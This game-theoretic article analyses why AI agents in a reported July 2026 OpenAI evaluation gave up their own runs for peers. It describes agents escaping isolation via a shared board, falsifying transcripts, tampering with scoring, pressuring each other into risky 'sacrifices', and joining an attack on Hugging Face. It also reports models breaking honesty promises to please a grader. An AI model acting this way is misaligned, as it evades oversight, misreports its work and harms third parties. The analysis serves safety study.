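# Explaining self-sacrificing and collectively oriented behaviour by AI agents with game-theoretic models

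## Games, payoffs and what counts as self-sacrifice

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on an assigned task over many steps by running code, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Developers often run hundreds or thousands of agents at once, and agents that can reach one another sometimes cooperate. Occasionally an agent gives up its own chance of success so that others may succeed. The best documented case dates from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a shared message board. Some of them ran tests in which an agent risked failing its own task to gain information for the rest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) call these tests "self-risking experiments" in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

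It is puzzling that an agent would choose to fail a task, given how developers train such agents. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. Passing the task usually earns a high reward, so after many thousands of rounds one would expect the agent to try hard to pass, and perhaps to cheat when it can't pass honestly.

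Game theory is a natural tool for studying self-sacrifice because it deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose, but using it requires care about what the players are maximising.

### Two games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how agents' interacting choices produce outcomes with respect to the agents' preferences, or utilities, including outcomes that none of them intended. The agents are called players. A strategy is a player's full plan for what to do in any situation that could arise in the game. In a game with a single move, the strategy is just that move. Each combination of strategies leads to an outcome, and a payoff is what a player receives from that outcome.

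The most famous game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out a version of it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners to explain it to an audience of psychologists. Two AI agents can play it just as well. Suppose each can spend time helping the other (cooperate) or spend all its time on itself (defect), with these payoffs in points, agent A's first:

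| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore A's strictly dominant strategy, meaning that it gives A more than cooperating does, whatever B chooses. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, though both could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. An agent that switches to cooperating while the other defects drops from 1 to 0. In every other outcome, a cooperating agent can gain by switching to defection, going from 3 to 5 if the other cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the other defects.

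A doesn't have to know B's payoffs, or whether B is rational, because defecting is better for A whatever B does. A doesn't have to be selfish either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), players who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or otherwise, may each end up with less than if they had not done so. Two agents that each care only about raising money for a different charity could face exactly this table.

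The same conflict appears with more players in the public goods game. Suppose four agents each have 10 units of computing time. An agent can keep its units or put them in a common pool, which is doubled and then split equally among all four, regardless of what each put in. Each contributed unit becomes two, but the contributor gets only half a unit back, so it loses half a unit while the group gains one. Each agent ends with 20 units if all contribute everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. But a single agent that keeps its units while the other three contribute everything ends with 25 (its own 10, plus 15 from the pool), and a lone contributor ends with 5 while the others have 15.

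Keeping everything is again the dominant strategy. In general, with N players and a pool that multiplies contributions by m, a contributor gets back m/N per unit. The game is a social dilemma when m is between 1 and N. Each player then loses by contributing, because m/N is less than 1, but all do better if everyone contributes, because m is greater than 1.

Information on a board that every agent can read works much like the pool, since an agent can read it without having contributed anything. The difference is that reading a message doesn't use it up, so the total benefit can grow with the number of readers while the author's own benefit stays the same. The group can therefore gain far more than the author gives up.

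### Score, training reward and utility

The points in these games represent what the players want. Experimenters can pay human subjects money and hope that it approximates what they want. For AI agents, at least three quantities could go in the payoff table, and it is easy to confuse them.

An agent's score is the result recorded for its own assigned task, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Its training reward is the number that reinforcement learning uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Its utility is the quantity that its choices maximise in a game-theoretic model. Logs record the score and the training reward, but utility is part of a theory about the agent, which may be wrong.

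Score and training reward can diverge even when an agent works alone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of agents that learn to play NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. Winning, called Ascension, is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore commonly reward the points that players earn in the game for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon. The agents accumulated points and neglected Ascension. If Ascension is the assigned task, their training reward rose without a matching rise in their score.

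In a group, a single act can lower an agent's own expected score while raising its expected training reward. Suppose a developer trains three agents and gives each a reward equal to the number of tasks the whole team passes. Agent A has a 0.5 chance of passing its own task, and its two teammates have a 0.2 chance each. A can drop its task and build a tool that raises each teammate's chance to 0.6. A's expected score then falls from 0.5 to 0, while its expected training reward rises from 0.9 to 1.2.

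Whether dropping the task raises or lowers A's utility depends on how much A values its teammates' passes. If A cares only about its own score, dropping the task lowers its utility. If A gives a teammate's pass half the weight of its own, its utility still falls, from 0.7 to 0.6. If A weighs all passes equally, its utility rises from 0.9 to 1.2, so a utility-maximising agent would drop the task.

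Suppose the same agent faces the same choice in a test after training. The test measures the agent without adjusting it, so there is no training reward to win or lose. An agent that weighs all passes equally still drops its task, and its score still falls from 0.5 to 0. The July 2026 case was similar. In its technical report, OpenAI says the incident happened during evaluation runs and traces some of the behaviour behind it to positive rewards earlier in training. The agents that ruined their own runs risked their scores but gave up no training reward, even if they had learned their habits from it.

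Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that even extensive training need not make an agent's utility the same as its training reward, or make the agent want reward for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In Turner's example, such an agent would take the reward for eating pizza over the pizza. An agent can collect a great deal of reward in training without becoming a reward optimizer, because training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, which need not have been a desire for reward.

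More recent evidence suggests that some agents do move towards reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of the same AI model on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, and checked whether the copies behaved differently. They used snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise of honesty to finish a coding task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the setting, so these figures don't justify treating every agent as a reward maximiser.

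Even a thorough reward-seeker would not always protect its own score, because it acts on what it believes the grader rewards. If it believed that the grader credits the whole group, it might well give up its own task. Anyone explaining sacrifice therefore has to state which utility function they assume, preferably before looking at the behaviour, since with enough freedom one can fit some utility function to almost anything an agent does.

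### What self-sacrifice is

An action is self-sacrificing if it lowers the agent's own expected score and the agent takes it to benefit other agents.

We measure the agent's loss in score because measuring it in utility would make the question trivial. If an agent's utility includes everything it cares about, and it always picks the option with the highest utility, it never sacrifices utility. Even an agent that wrecked its own run out of concern for its peers would have chosen its highest-utility option. Measuring the loss in score lets us identify a sacrifice and still ask whether some plausible utility function accounts for it.

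The word "expected" means that risks count as well as certain losses. An agent that lets its chance of passing fall from 0.6 to 0.4 for the sake of its peers has given up 0.2 of an expected pass, even if it goes on to pass. The size of the sacrifice also depends on whose estimate is used. An agent that wrongly believes its task is hopeless may think it is giving up almost nothing, while a better-informed observer sees a large sacrifice. We need the agent's own estimate to explain its choice, since it acted on that estimate, and the accurate one to measure how much it gave up.

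Several other kinds of behaviour look like self-sacrifice from outside. An agent that posts the fix for a bug it has already solved helps its peers, but if posting takes negligible effort, its expected score stays the same. An agent with even slight goodwill would help in this way. Mutual benefit is even easier to explain. When two agents with the same task divide the search, each raises its own chance of passing, so a purely self-interested agent would join in. Some of the July agents formed teams like this.

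Obedience is harder to separate from sacrifice. An agent may lower its own score because a user or another agent told it to, without considering whether anyone gains. One of the July agents reasoned, "We should obey collective", which could express deference, concern for the group or both. A useful test is to vary the instruction and the benefit separately. The agent is obeying if it would still wreck its run when the order helps nobody, and sacrificing if it would do so without an order once it saw the benefit. Investigators can rarely rerun a real incident this way, so the motive will often remain unclear.

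In cases of error, the agent suffers a loss it didn't intend. Wijk and colleagues found agents that crashed or disabled their own runs by making mistakes in risky experiments. If an agent accepted the risk of a crash for the group's sake, it made a sacrifice by taking that risk, whether or not it crashed. If it didn't know a crash was possible, the crash was just a mistake, even if it helped someone.

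### The worked game

The worked game is a small numerical example for comparing explanations on equal terms. An agent has probability p of passing its own task, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It can carry on, or it can end its run in a way that gives n peers information. If it ends its run, it is certain to fail, but each peer's chance of passing rises by d.

If n = 100 and d = 0.01, the peers together gain n × d = 1 expected pass. The information might help every peer slightly, or there might be a one-in-a-hundred chance that the experiment uncovers something decisive, which lets all 100 peers pass where all would otherwise have failed. The expected gain is the same in both cases.

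Two agents face the choice, one nearly out of options (p = 0.02) and the other doing well (p = 0.6).

| | Agent at p = 0.02 | Agent at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Own expected score if it carries on | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Own expected score if it ends its run | 0 | 0 |
| Expected passes gained by peers | 1 | 1 |
| Net gain for the whole group | 0.98 | 0.4 |

Both agents should end their runs if the aim is to maximise the group's total passes, but the case is much stronger for the agent at 0.02, which gives up only that fraction of a pass to produce a whole one.

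Suppose now that each agent's utility is its own expected score. The struggling agent compares 0.02 with 0 and carries on, and the other compares 0.6 with 0 and does the same. Neither n nor d appears in the comparison, so making the benefit bigger changes nothing. Both agents would still carry on with a million peers instead of 100. The peers' choices don't change the decision either. If some of them have already ended their own runs and raised this agent's chance, it has more to lose by following them. Carrying on is a dominant strategy for any p above zero, and the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which nobody ends a run.

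To that extent the worked game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but here the group does badly if everybody cooperates. If all 101 agents ended their runs, they would all fail, and the information would reach nobody who could use it. The group does best when some agents give up their runs and others carry on, so any explanation of sacrifice in a group of similar agents must also explain how they come to take different roles.

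An agent that maximises its own score and knows its own chances will not end its run in this game. Any explanation of why an agent would do so must therefore involve different payoffs, beliefs or reasoning. The payoffs are different if the agent's utility includes its peers' passes, or if the peers can return the help later. The beliefs are different if the agent is convinced that its own task is already lost, or that the grader credits the group. The agent might also reason differently, by asking what all agents like it ought to do instead of what its single choice will cause.

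## What OpenAI's agents gave up for one another in July 2026

During the July 2026 incident, some agents faced a choice much like the one in the worked game. OpenAI published its account of the incident on August 26, 2026, the same day that an independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues appeared. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

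### How separate agents came to share a board

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave each a separate virtual computer, with no intended way to contact the others. Each agent had a budget that limited how long it could work, and some budgets lasted for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack that followed ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

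Many of the tasks were impossible to do as instructed. ExploitGym's makers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the test programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These make up 22% of the set, but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The board therefore brought together agents that had little chance of passing honestly.

An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the board on the evening of July 8. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed that other agents were using the same internal service to install software. It found that it could leave messages there and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models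 and datasets. A few agents read the board and did not take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that reasoned, "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

### Why agents thought they had already failed

Within four hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted those flags at once, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check each agent's transcript, the record of everything the agent had done, and fail any agent that had got its flag improperly.

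They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its own flag in this way. They thought the scorer would come across the earlier sighting and fail a poisoned agent even if it later found a proper solution. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

The belief was mistaken, because OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which checked only the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out.

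This mistake makes it hard to measure what anyone gave up. A poisoned agent with a correct flag thought its chance of passing was close to 0, when it was close to 1. The agent was also wrong about what would help its peers. There was no check to get past, and if its peers had learned this, they could have submitted their flags and passed. Some agents hoped to run an experiment in which one agent would submit its answer and the others on the board would learn whether it had passed. Such an experiment might have exposed the mistake, but Wijk and colleagues describe none that did.

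### Experiments that could end a run

An agent working alone could learn very little about the scorer, because scoring began only after the agent had submitted its answer and its run had ended. With the board, an agent could leave behind a small program that would send information about the scoring to agents that were still running. The submitting agent gained nothing from this and took a risk, because a fault in the program could make the scoring fail.

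Other experiments were more dangerous. Some agents tried to shut down the test program they were supposed to break into, hoping that an easier version prepared by the group would take its place. If it didn't, the agent couldn't get the original back and would almost certainly fail. Others tested ways of falsifying their own transcripts, and a mistake could crash an agent's computer or cut it off from its tools. On the evening of July 9, one agent warned the rest to stop a test of this kind because the volunteers had all gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm that the test was the cause.

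The first agents to leave reporting programs behind did so voluntarily on July 9. They were near the end of their budgets and would soon have had to submit anyway. In the investigators' paraphrase, one reasoned that it wouldn't see the results after it exited but that helping would be altruistic. Another wrote that the diagnostics were "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add."

These attempts showed that the method could work, but interest faded until an agent called PHASEONE[big] took up the method. (The bracketed word stands in for a part of the name that OpenAI redacted.) PHASEONE[big] had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, and it took over the founder's notes. It became one of the main organisers on the board and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It was itself poisoned, so any discovery that helped poisoned agents would benefit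 it too.

PHASEONE[big] appointed some long-running agents as recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run risky experiments. Wijk and colleagues call the recruits "sacrificial" agents in their summary of the findings. Choosing these agents made sense for the group, because an agent that has almost used up its budget has little time left to solve its own task. It also shows one way similar agents can take on different roles, since the recruiters decided whom to ask by how much budget each agent had left.

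The recruits' attempts on July 10 seem to have produced nothing. Early on July 11 the recruiters found an agent called URI23816B, and at least a dozen others offered files and corrections for its reporting program. After URI23816B submitted, the start of the command that ran the scorer appeared on the board. No agent could have learned this alone, and later agents used it to plan more precise experiments. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether URI23816B passed its own task.

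### What individual agents decided

An agent called 53927 took one of the earliest risks. Another agent had reported that its computer crashed and then restarted with its test program working again, and the group wanted to learn how to reproduce this. A third agent urged 53927, which had a small budget left, to back up its work and try, openly warning that it might lose the rest of that budget. 53927 agreed and said it would report back, but never did. Its transcript ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes the other agents became convinced the loss was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. 53927 had accepted a risk rather than a certain loss, but its failure gave the group a useful warning.

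The agent that authorised another recruit's experiment put the terms more bluntly, telling the recruit to shut down its test program only if it accepted "permadeath". The recruit believed it was poisoned and reasoned, "For our own, no way fix." (Agents in these transcripts often write "we" and "our" when they mean only themselves.) The recruit also noted that the team was asking for the test, and decided to go ahead.

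KAM1196A was more reluctant. It promised to run a similar experiment, reasoning that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that it should obey the collective, but then tried to postpone it for two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, pressed it to keep its promise, writing that KAM1196A was poisoned, "so NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". Wijk and colleagues believe that "oracle" refers to the information the experiment would produce. In terms of the worked game, ARVO36861B was telling KAM1196A that its p was zero and that n × d was in the hundreds.

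KAM1196A then did what it called an "emotional check". Its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". It wrote that being poisoned had lowered its own value and that the information would be worth a lot to many others. It concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice", and resolved to honour its promise. The passage mentions a low estimate of the agent's own chances, the benefit to others, fairness and the promise, but doesn't show which was decisive.

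KAM1196A may not have carried out the experiment. Wijk and colleagues pieced ARVO36861B's message together from two fragments and didn't confirm what happened afterwards. The message seems to ask KAM1196A to submit a deliberately wrong answer in place of the flag it had worked out. If KAM1196A did so, it gave up a pass. If it submitted the flag instead, it probably passed, unless the experiment disturbed the scoring.

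KAM1196A may not have thought its own task was hopeless, either. On July 11 it developed a new way to falsify its transcript and thought this might let it pass. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether this happened before or after the exchange with ARVO36861B.

EARLY[big] had more to lose than most recruits because it still had a very large budget. Other agents wanted it to submit early as part of an ambitious experiment on the scorer. It was poisoned, but it still worried that "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" The others told it to go ahead in a message that included "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It eventually agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues discovered this attempt late in their investigation and couldn't find out how it went.

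EARLY[big] seems to have used "our own utility" to mean its own expected score. If it had cared only about that score, a chance near zero would have meant it had little to lose, but would have given it no reason to make the sacrifice. It must also have given some weight to the benefit to the team or to the instruction to go ahead.

One agent, 49903, decided against taking the risk. It had proposed leaving a reporting program behind, and several others had tried this at its suggestion. When its own turn came to submit, it planned a more ambitious version that would also tamper with the scoring. It was more than 90% confident in the evidence for the flag it had already worked out. It estimated that the tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and put the risk of ruining its run at "maybe >20%". It deleted the program minutes before submitting.

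49903 doesn't mention its peers in the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote. It compares a small gain with a larger risk, much as an agent that cared only about its own score would. It also took seriously the possibility that the scorer would accept its flag, in which case it had a good chance of passing and so had something to lose. KAM1196A, EARLY[big] and the agent that accepted "permadeath" all thought their chances were poor because they had been poisoned.

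This contrast suggests that agents gave up their runs more readily when they expected to fail anyway, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a handful of cases that the investigators picked for being striking. Agent 49903 also thought the group already had strong evidence about the flags, so it may have expected that taking the risk would do little to help the others.

Pressure from other agents may also explain some of the decisions. OpenAI describes an agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. After another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent went ahead, reasoning that authorisation had arrived. KAM1196A and EARLY[big] similarly had doubts and then agreed after other agents told them to proceed, although the agent in OpenAI's example wasn't sacrificing anything.

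### Motives for joining the attack

The investigation's one set of figures on motives concerns the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on July 11, the busiest hour for joining. The AI agents tagged every motive they found in each transcript, so one transcript could have several.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
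|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning help | 21 |

When the AI agents had to pick one main motive for each transcript, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the tags in detail.

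These figures are weak evidence about self-sacrifice. An agent could join the attack without giving up its own chance of passing, and if the attack revealed how to satisfy the scorer, that agent would benefit too. OpenAI quotes one agent reasoning similarly about helping a peer, noting that "our task doesn't benefit" but that the collective might find a "generic route" if someone had more time. The table doesn't show that 21% of the agents were altruists, or that only 21% of those who risked their own runs did so to help others.

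Nobody has counted the self-risking experiments. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that helped others without a clear benefit to their own tasks and found many examples, but they give no total. A separate search found 351 messages that looked like reports from programs left behind by agents that had submitted. The investigators expect most to be false positives, partly because agents often set off their own programs by accident.

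The number of refusals is also missing, so we can't tell from the published cases how willing agents were to sacrifice their runs. If 15 agents agreed out of 20 approached, they were very willing, but if 15 agreed out of 500, the recruiters had found the few that were.

### How far to trust the record

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They couldn't read them all themselves, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One investigator half-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

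The AI agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reading about, so they may have made those agents' reasoning and cooperation look better than they were. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

The choice of excerpts is another source of bias. The AI agents searched for interesting passages and rated them, and the investigators read mainly the passages these agents selected. An agent that ignored a recruiter without comment would be less likely to appear in the report than one that struggled to decide whether to sacrifice itself for its team.

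OpenAI also let the investigators quote only thirty passages from the agents' private reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. Exact wording can matter a great deal when judging motive. The investigators only paraphrased the agent that thought helping would be "altruistic", so it may not have used that word. The quotations from KAM1196A, EARLY[big] and 49903 are in the agents' own words, though with gaps.

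The investigators often don't know how a run ended. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because something external shut them down, so an abrupt ending alone is not a sign of sacrifice. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how those runs ended or, in general, what agents submitted when their budgets ran out.

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to limit the investigation to seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained the main model. Readers commenting on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to these restrictions, and some argued that the investigation should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where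 they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they considered their working relationship with OpenAI when making judgement calls about edits and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

Even a complete and accurate record of what the agents wrote would leave some doubt about why they acted. An agent's written reasoning may omit something that influenced its choice, or justify a choice it was going to make anyway. KAM1196A wrote that being poisoned lowered its own value, but ARVO36861B had already told it much the same thing. The message may have changed KAM1196A's estimate of its chances, or KAM1196A may have given in to the pressure and then repeated the argument as a justification.

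Researchers could help separate these possibilities by putting the same model in KAM1196A's position many times. They could tell it in some runs that it was poisoned and in others that it could still pass, and vary how hard the other agents pressed it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident.

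## Self-interest when an agent has little left to lose

The simplest explanation of the July sacrifices is that the agents expected to fail anyway. An agent with a hopeless task gives up nothing by ending its run, so perhaps it could help its peers without caring much about them. Recruiters made a similar argument, and several agents repeated it to themselves before they agreed.

In the worked game, the struggling agent gives up only p, its 0.02 chance of passing, by ending the run. But an agent that cares only about its own score carries on whenever p is above zero, even at one in a million. At exactly zero it is indifferent, so an order, a habit or chance could decide what it does. A low p means the agent has less to lose by ending the run, but doesn't give it a reason to do so.

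### The break-even weight

Suppose the agent gives its own pass a weight of 1 and each peer's pass a weight of w. If it ends its run, it loses p and each of n peers gains d, which is worth w × n × d to the agent. It therefore ends its run if w is greater than the break-even weight, p/(nd).

If 100 peers gain 0.01 each, nd is 1. The struggling agent's break-even weight is then 0.02, so it will end its run if it values a peer's pass at more than a fiftieth of its own. The agent at 0.6 will end its run only if it values a peer's pass at more than three-fifths of its own.

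For an agent that cared only about its own score, the benefit to peers dropped out of the comparison. Once w is above zero, that benefit matters as much as the cost:

| Agent's own chance (p) | Break-even weight if peers gain 0.1 passes | If peers gain 1 pass | If peers gain 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.003 |

The last column roughly matches ARVO36861B's claim to KAM1196A that the experiment would save "hundreds". An agent that believed this would need hardly any concern for its peers, even if its own prospects were good. In the first column, the agent at 0.6 would have to value a peer's pass six times as much as its own.

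An agent that only risks its run gives up less than p. If leaving a reporting program behind has a 5% chance of spoiling the scoring, an agent with p = 0.6 lowers its chance of passing by 0.03. The volunteers of July 9 were in this position, since they would soon have had to submit anyway.

The low-stakes explanation therefore also requires the agent to put some positive weight, w, on its peers' passes, though perhaps only a small one. That weight could have several sources, including the main model's training to collaborate with other agents. Because a small weight is enough, a sacrifice by an agent with little chance of passing is poor evidence of strong concern for others. If an agent with a 0.02 chance of passing gives up its run to gain its peers one expected pass, we learn only that its w is above 0.02, assuming it was weighing its peers' passes at all.

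### Who agreed and who held back

The recruiters' preference for agents with little budget left made sense even when those agents were poisoned, because the group might find a way to satisfy the scorer while a poisoned agent was still running. Suppose a poisoned agent estimates a 2% chance of success if it submits now, and a 10% chance that the group will find a reliable fix before its budget runs out. Its p is then about 0.12 (0.02 plus a tenth of the remaining 0.98). A similar agent near the end of its budget might put the chance of a fix at 1%, so its p would be about 0.03.

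This would explain why EARLY[big] and KAM1196A were reluctant to give up their remaining budgets although both were poisoned. If they had been certain of failing, they would have had no score to lose by going ahead.

Agent 49903 had more to lose, and it backed out. Suppose its chance of passing was 0.9, assuming the scorer wanted only a correct flag. By its own rough figures, tampering with the scoring could add at most 0.05 to that chance but carried a 20% risk of ruining the run. Its chance would fall to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, a loss of 0.14. If its peers stood to gain one pass, it would have gone ahead only if it gave their passes a weight above 0.14 relative to its own. If they already had good evidence about the flags and stood to gain only a tenth of a pass, the weight would have had to exceed 1.4, so even an agent that valued every pass equally would have refused.

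These cases fit the low-stakes explanation, but they don't test it well. Recruiters mostly approached agents with small budgets, so most of those that agreed would have had small budgets even if budget didn't affect their willingness. Without a count of refusals, nobody can compare how often agents agreed at different values of p.

Some agents with little chance of success may have had a selfish reason to experiment. Suppose an experiment has a 5% chance of replacing an agent's task with one it can solve, and otherwise ruins its run. An agent with a 60% chance of solving its current task would refuse, but an agent with a 2% chance would accept for its own sake. The agents that shut down their test programs were hoping for an easier replacement, so they could have been making the same gamble, although Wijk and colleagues aren't sure whether the replacement was always solvable or sometimes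 a dummy for testing the method.

A gamble of this kind doesn't explain the agent that accepted "permadeath". That agent reasoned that the scorer might reject its result even if it later broke into the replacement, so it expected to gain little for itself by succeeding. The gamble also doesn't explain the reporting programs, whose messages could arrive only after the sender had submitted.

An agent that cared only about its own score would also have let others take the risks, since everyone could read their discoveries on the board. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks, and a few stuck to those tasks throughout, but many joined whatever project was under way without much thought about whether they would benefit.

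### How the mistake about the scorer changed the calculation

The figures so far are estimates of what the agents believed. Because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, the true figures were very different for a poisoned agent that had worked out its flag correctly:

| | What a poisoned agent might have believed | With the scorer OpenAI used |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own chance if it carries on and submits its flag | 0.02 | Close to 1 |
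| Passes its peers gain from a way around the transcript check | 1 | 0 |
| Break-even weight | 0.02 | No weight is high enough |

The mistake made sacrifice look both less harmful to the agent and more useful than it was. An agent that ruined its run to help others get past the check may have given up an almost certain pass for nothing. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that the agents' efforts did not improve their evaluation scores.

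Learning that there was no check would have helped some agents far more than others. Agents that had impossible tasks and were avoiding looking at their flags could have gone from almost no chance of passing to near certainty. Poisoned agents that were going to submit their flags anyway would have gained nothing. But finding out required little sacrifice, since an agent could have submitted its correct flag and left a program to report the result.

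It was reasonable for the agents to expect a check, and they had understood the published ExploitGym paper correctly. Graber (2026) notes in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* that, under the paper's rules, an agent must both capture the flag and satisfy an AI judge that it used the intended weakness.

They weren't all certain, though, and one wrote on the board only that the flag "may fail" the check. If an agent believes with probability π that a check exists, and it is poisoned but has a correct flag, it should put its chance of passing, p, at 1 − π. This makes p 0.02 for an agent that is 98% sure of the check and 0.1 for one that is 90% sure, so the second agent's break-even weight is five times as high.

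Graber uses the same reasoning to explain which agents came to the board, assuming for simplicity that any agent that reads the board also sees its flag. Seeing the flag raises the chance of passing from 0 to 1 − π for an agent with an impossible task, but lowers it from 1 to 1 − π for an agent that is sure to solve its task honestly. Agents with impossible tasks therefore lose nothing by being poisoned, which fits the fact that a large share of the tasks agents discussed were never solved.

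Graber likewise takes the recruiters' promise of "NO scoring value loss" to mean that an agent with an impossible task has nothing further to lose. But that is true only if the agent is certain of the check. The agent loses nothing by being poisoned, but it loses 1 − π if it throws away its flag, as ARVO36861B seems to have asked KAM1196A to do.

### A model of the decision to attack

Graber mainly examines a different decision, whether to join the attack on Hugging Face. An attacker could keep working on its own task and might find something that helped it pass, so joining wasn't necessarily a sacrifice. The model is still useful here because it shows how much collective behaviour can follow from self-interest and beliefs about the scorer.

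The model is a mean field game, a type of game for very large numbers of interchangeable players. Tracking how each of 1,200 agents responds to each of the others would be impractical, so each agent responds to totals, such as how many agents are attacking at a given time. To solve the game, Graber guesses how the number of attackers changes over time, works out each agent's best response, and adds up the responses to get a new guess. Graber repeats this until the guess stops changing, which gives a Nash equilibrium.

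In the first version of the model, all agents are poisoned, hold correct flags and share the same belief π. Each has a fixed time at which its run ends, and chooses when to start attacking, if at all. Once it starts, it can't stop. A pass is worth 1, and the other quantities are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | Believed probability that the scorer checks how an agent got its flag |
| ψ | Rate at which an attacker expects to secure a fix for its own record |
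| η | Rate at which an attacker expects to be caught, which would end its run with a score of 0 |
| a | Rate at which attackers, in proportion to their number, find a general fix that works for everyone |
| ε | Weight an agent gives to the collective benefit of a general fix |
| M | Agents now on the board, as a share of all that ever read it |

A fix raises an agent's chance of passing from 1 − π to 1, so it is worth π. Being caught costs 1 − π, the chance the agent had before. An agent therefore has reason to attack when

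π × (ψ + ε × a × M) > (1 − π) × η.

The left side is the expected benefit per unit of time from the agent's own fix and from its contribution to a general one. The right side is the expected loss. As π rises, the agent has more to gain from a fix and less to lose from being caught, so the model includes the low-stakes argument. But here the argument can work without any concern for others, because the agent may still attack to get its own fix when ε is 0.

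Setting the two sides equal, with M at its highest value, gives the belief threshold:

π** = η / (ψ + η + ε × a × M).

If π, the chance of a check as the agents see it, is at or below π**, the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody attacks. From the published timeline of the incident, Graber calculates that M peaked at 0.474, when 572 of 1,206 agents were on the board. Graber uses the values ψ = 1, a = 1, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.99 to explore the model, not as estimates of the incident. With these values and M at its peak, the threshold is 0.5 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.47), or about 0.25, so nobody attacks if the agents put the chance of a check at 25% or less.

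Raising η to 4 lifts the threshold to about 0.73. At that level of danger, only agents that think they have less than a 27% chance of passing have a reason to attack.

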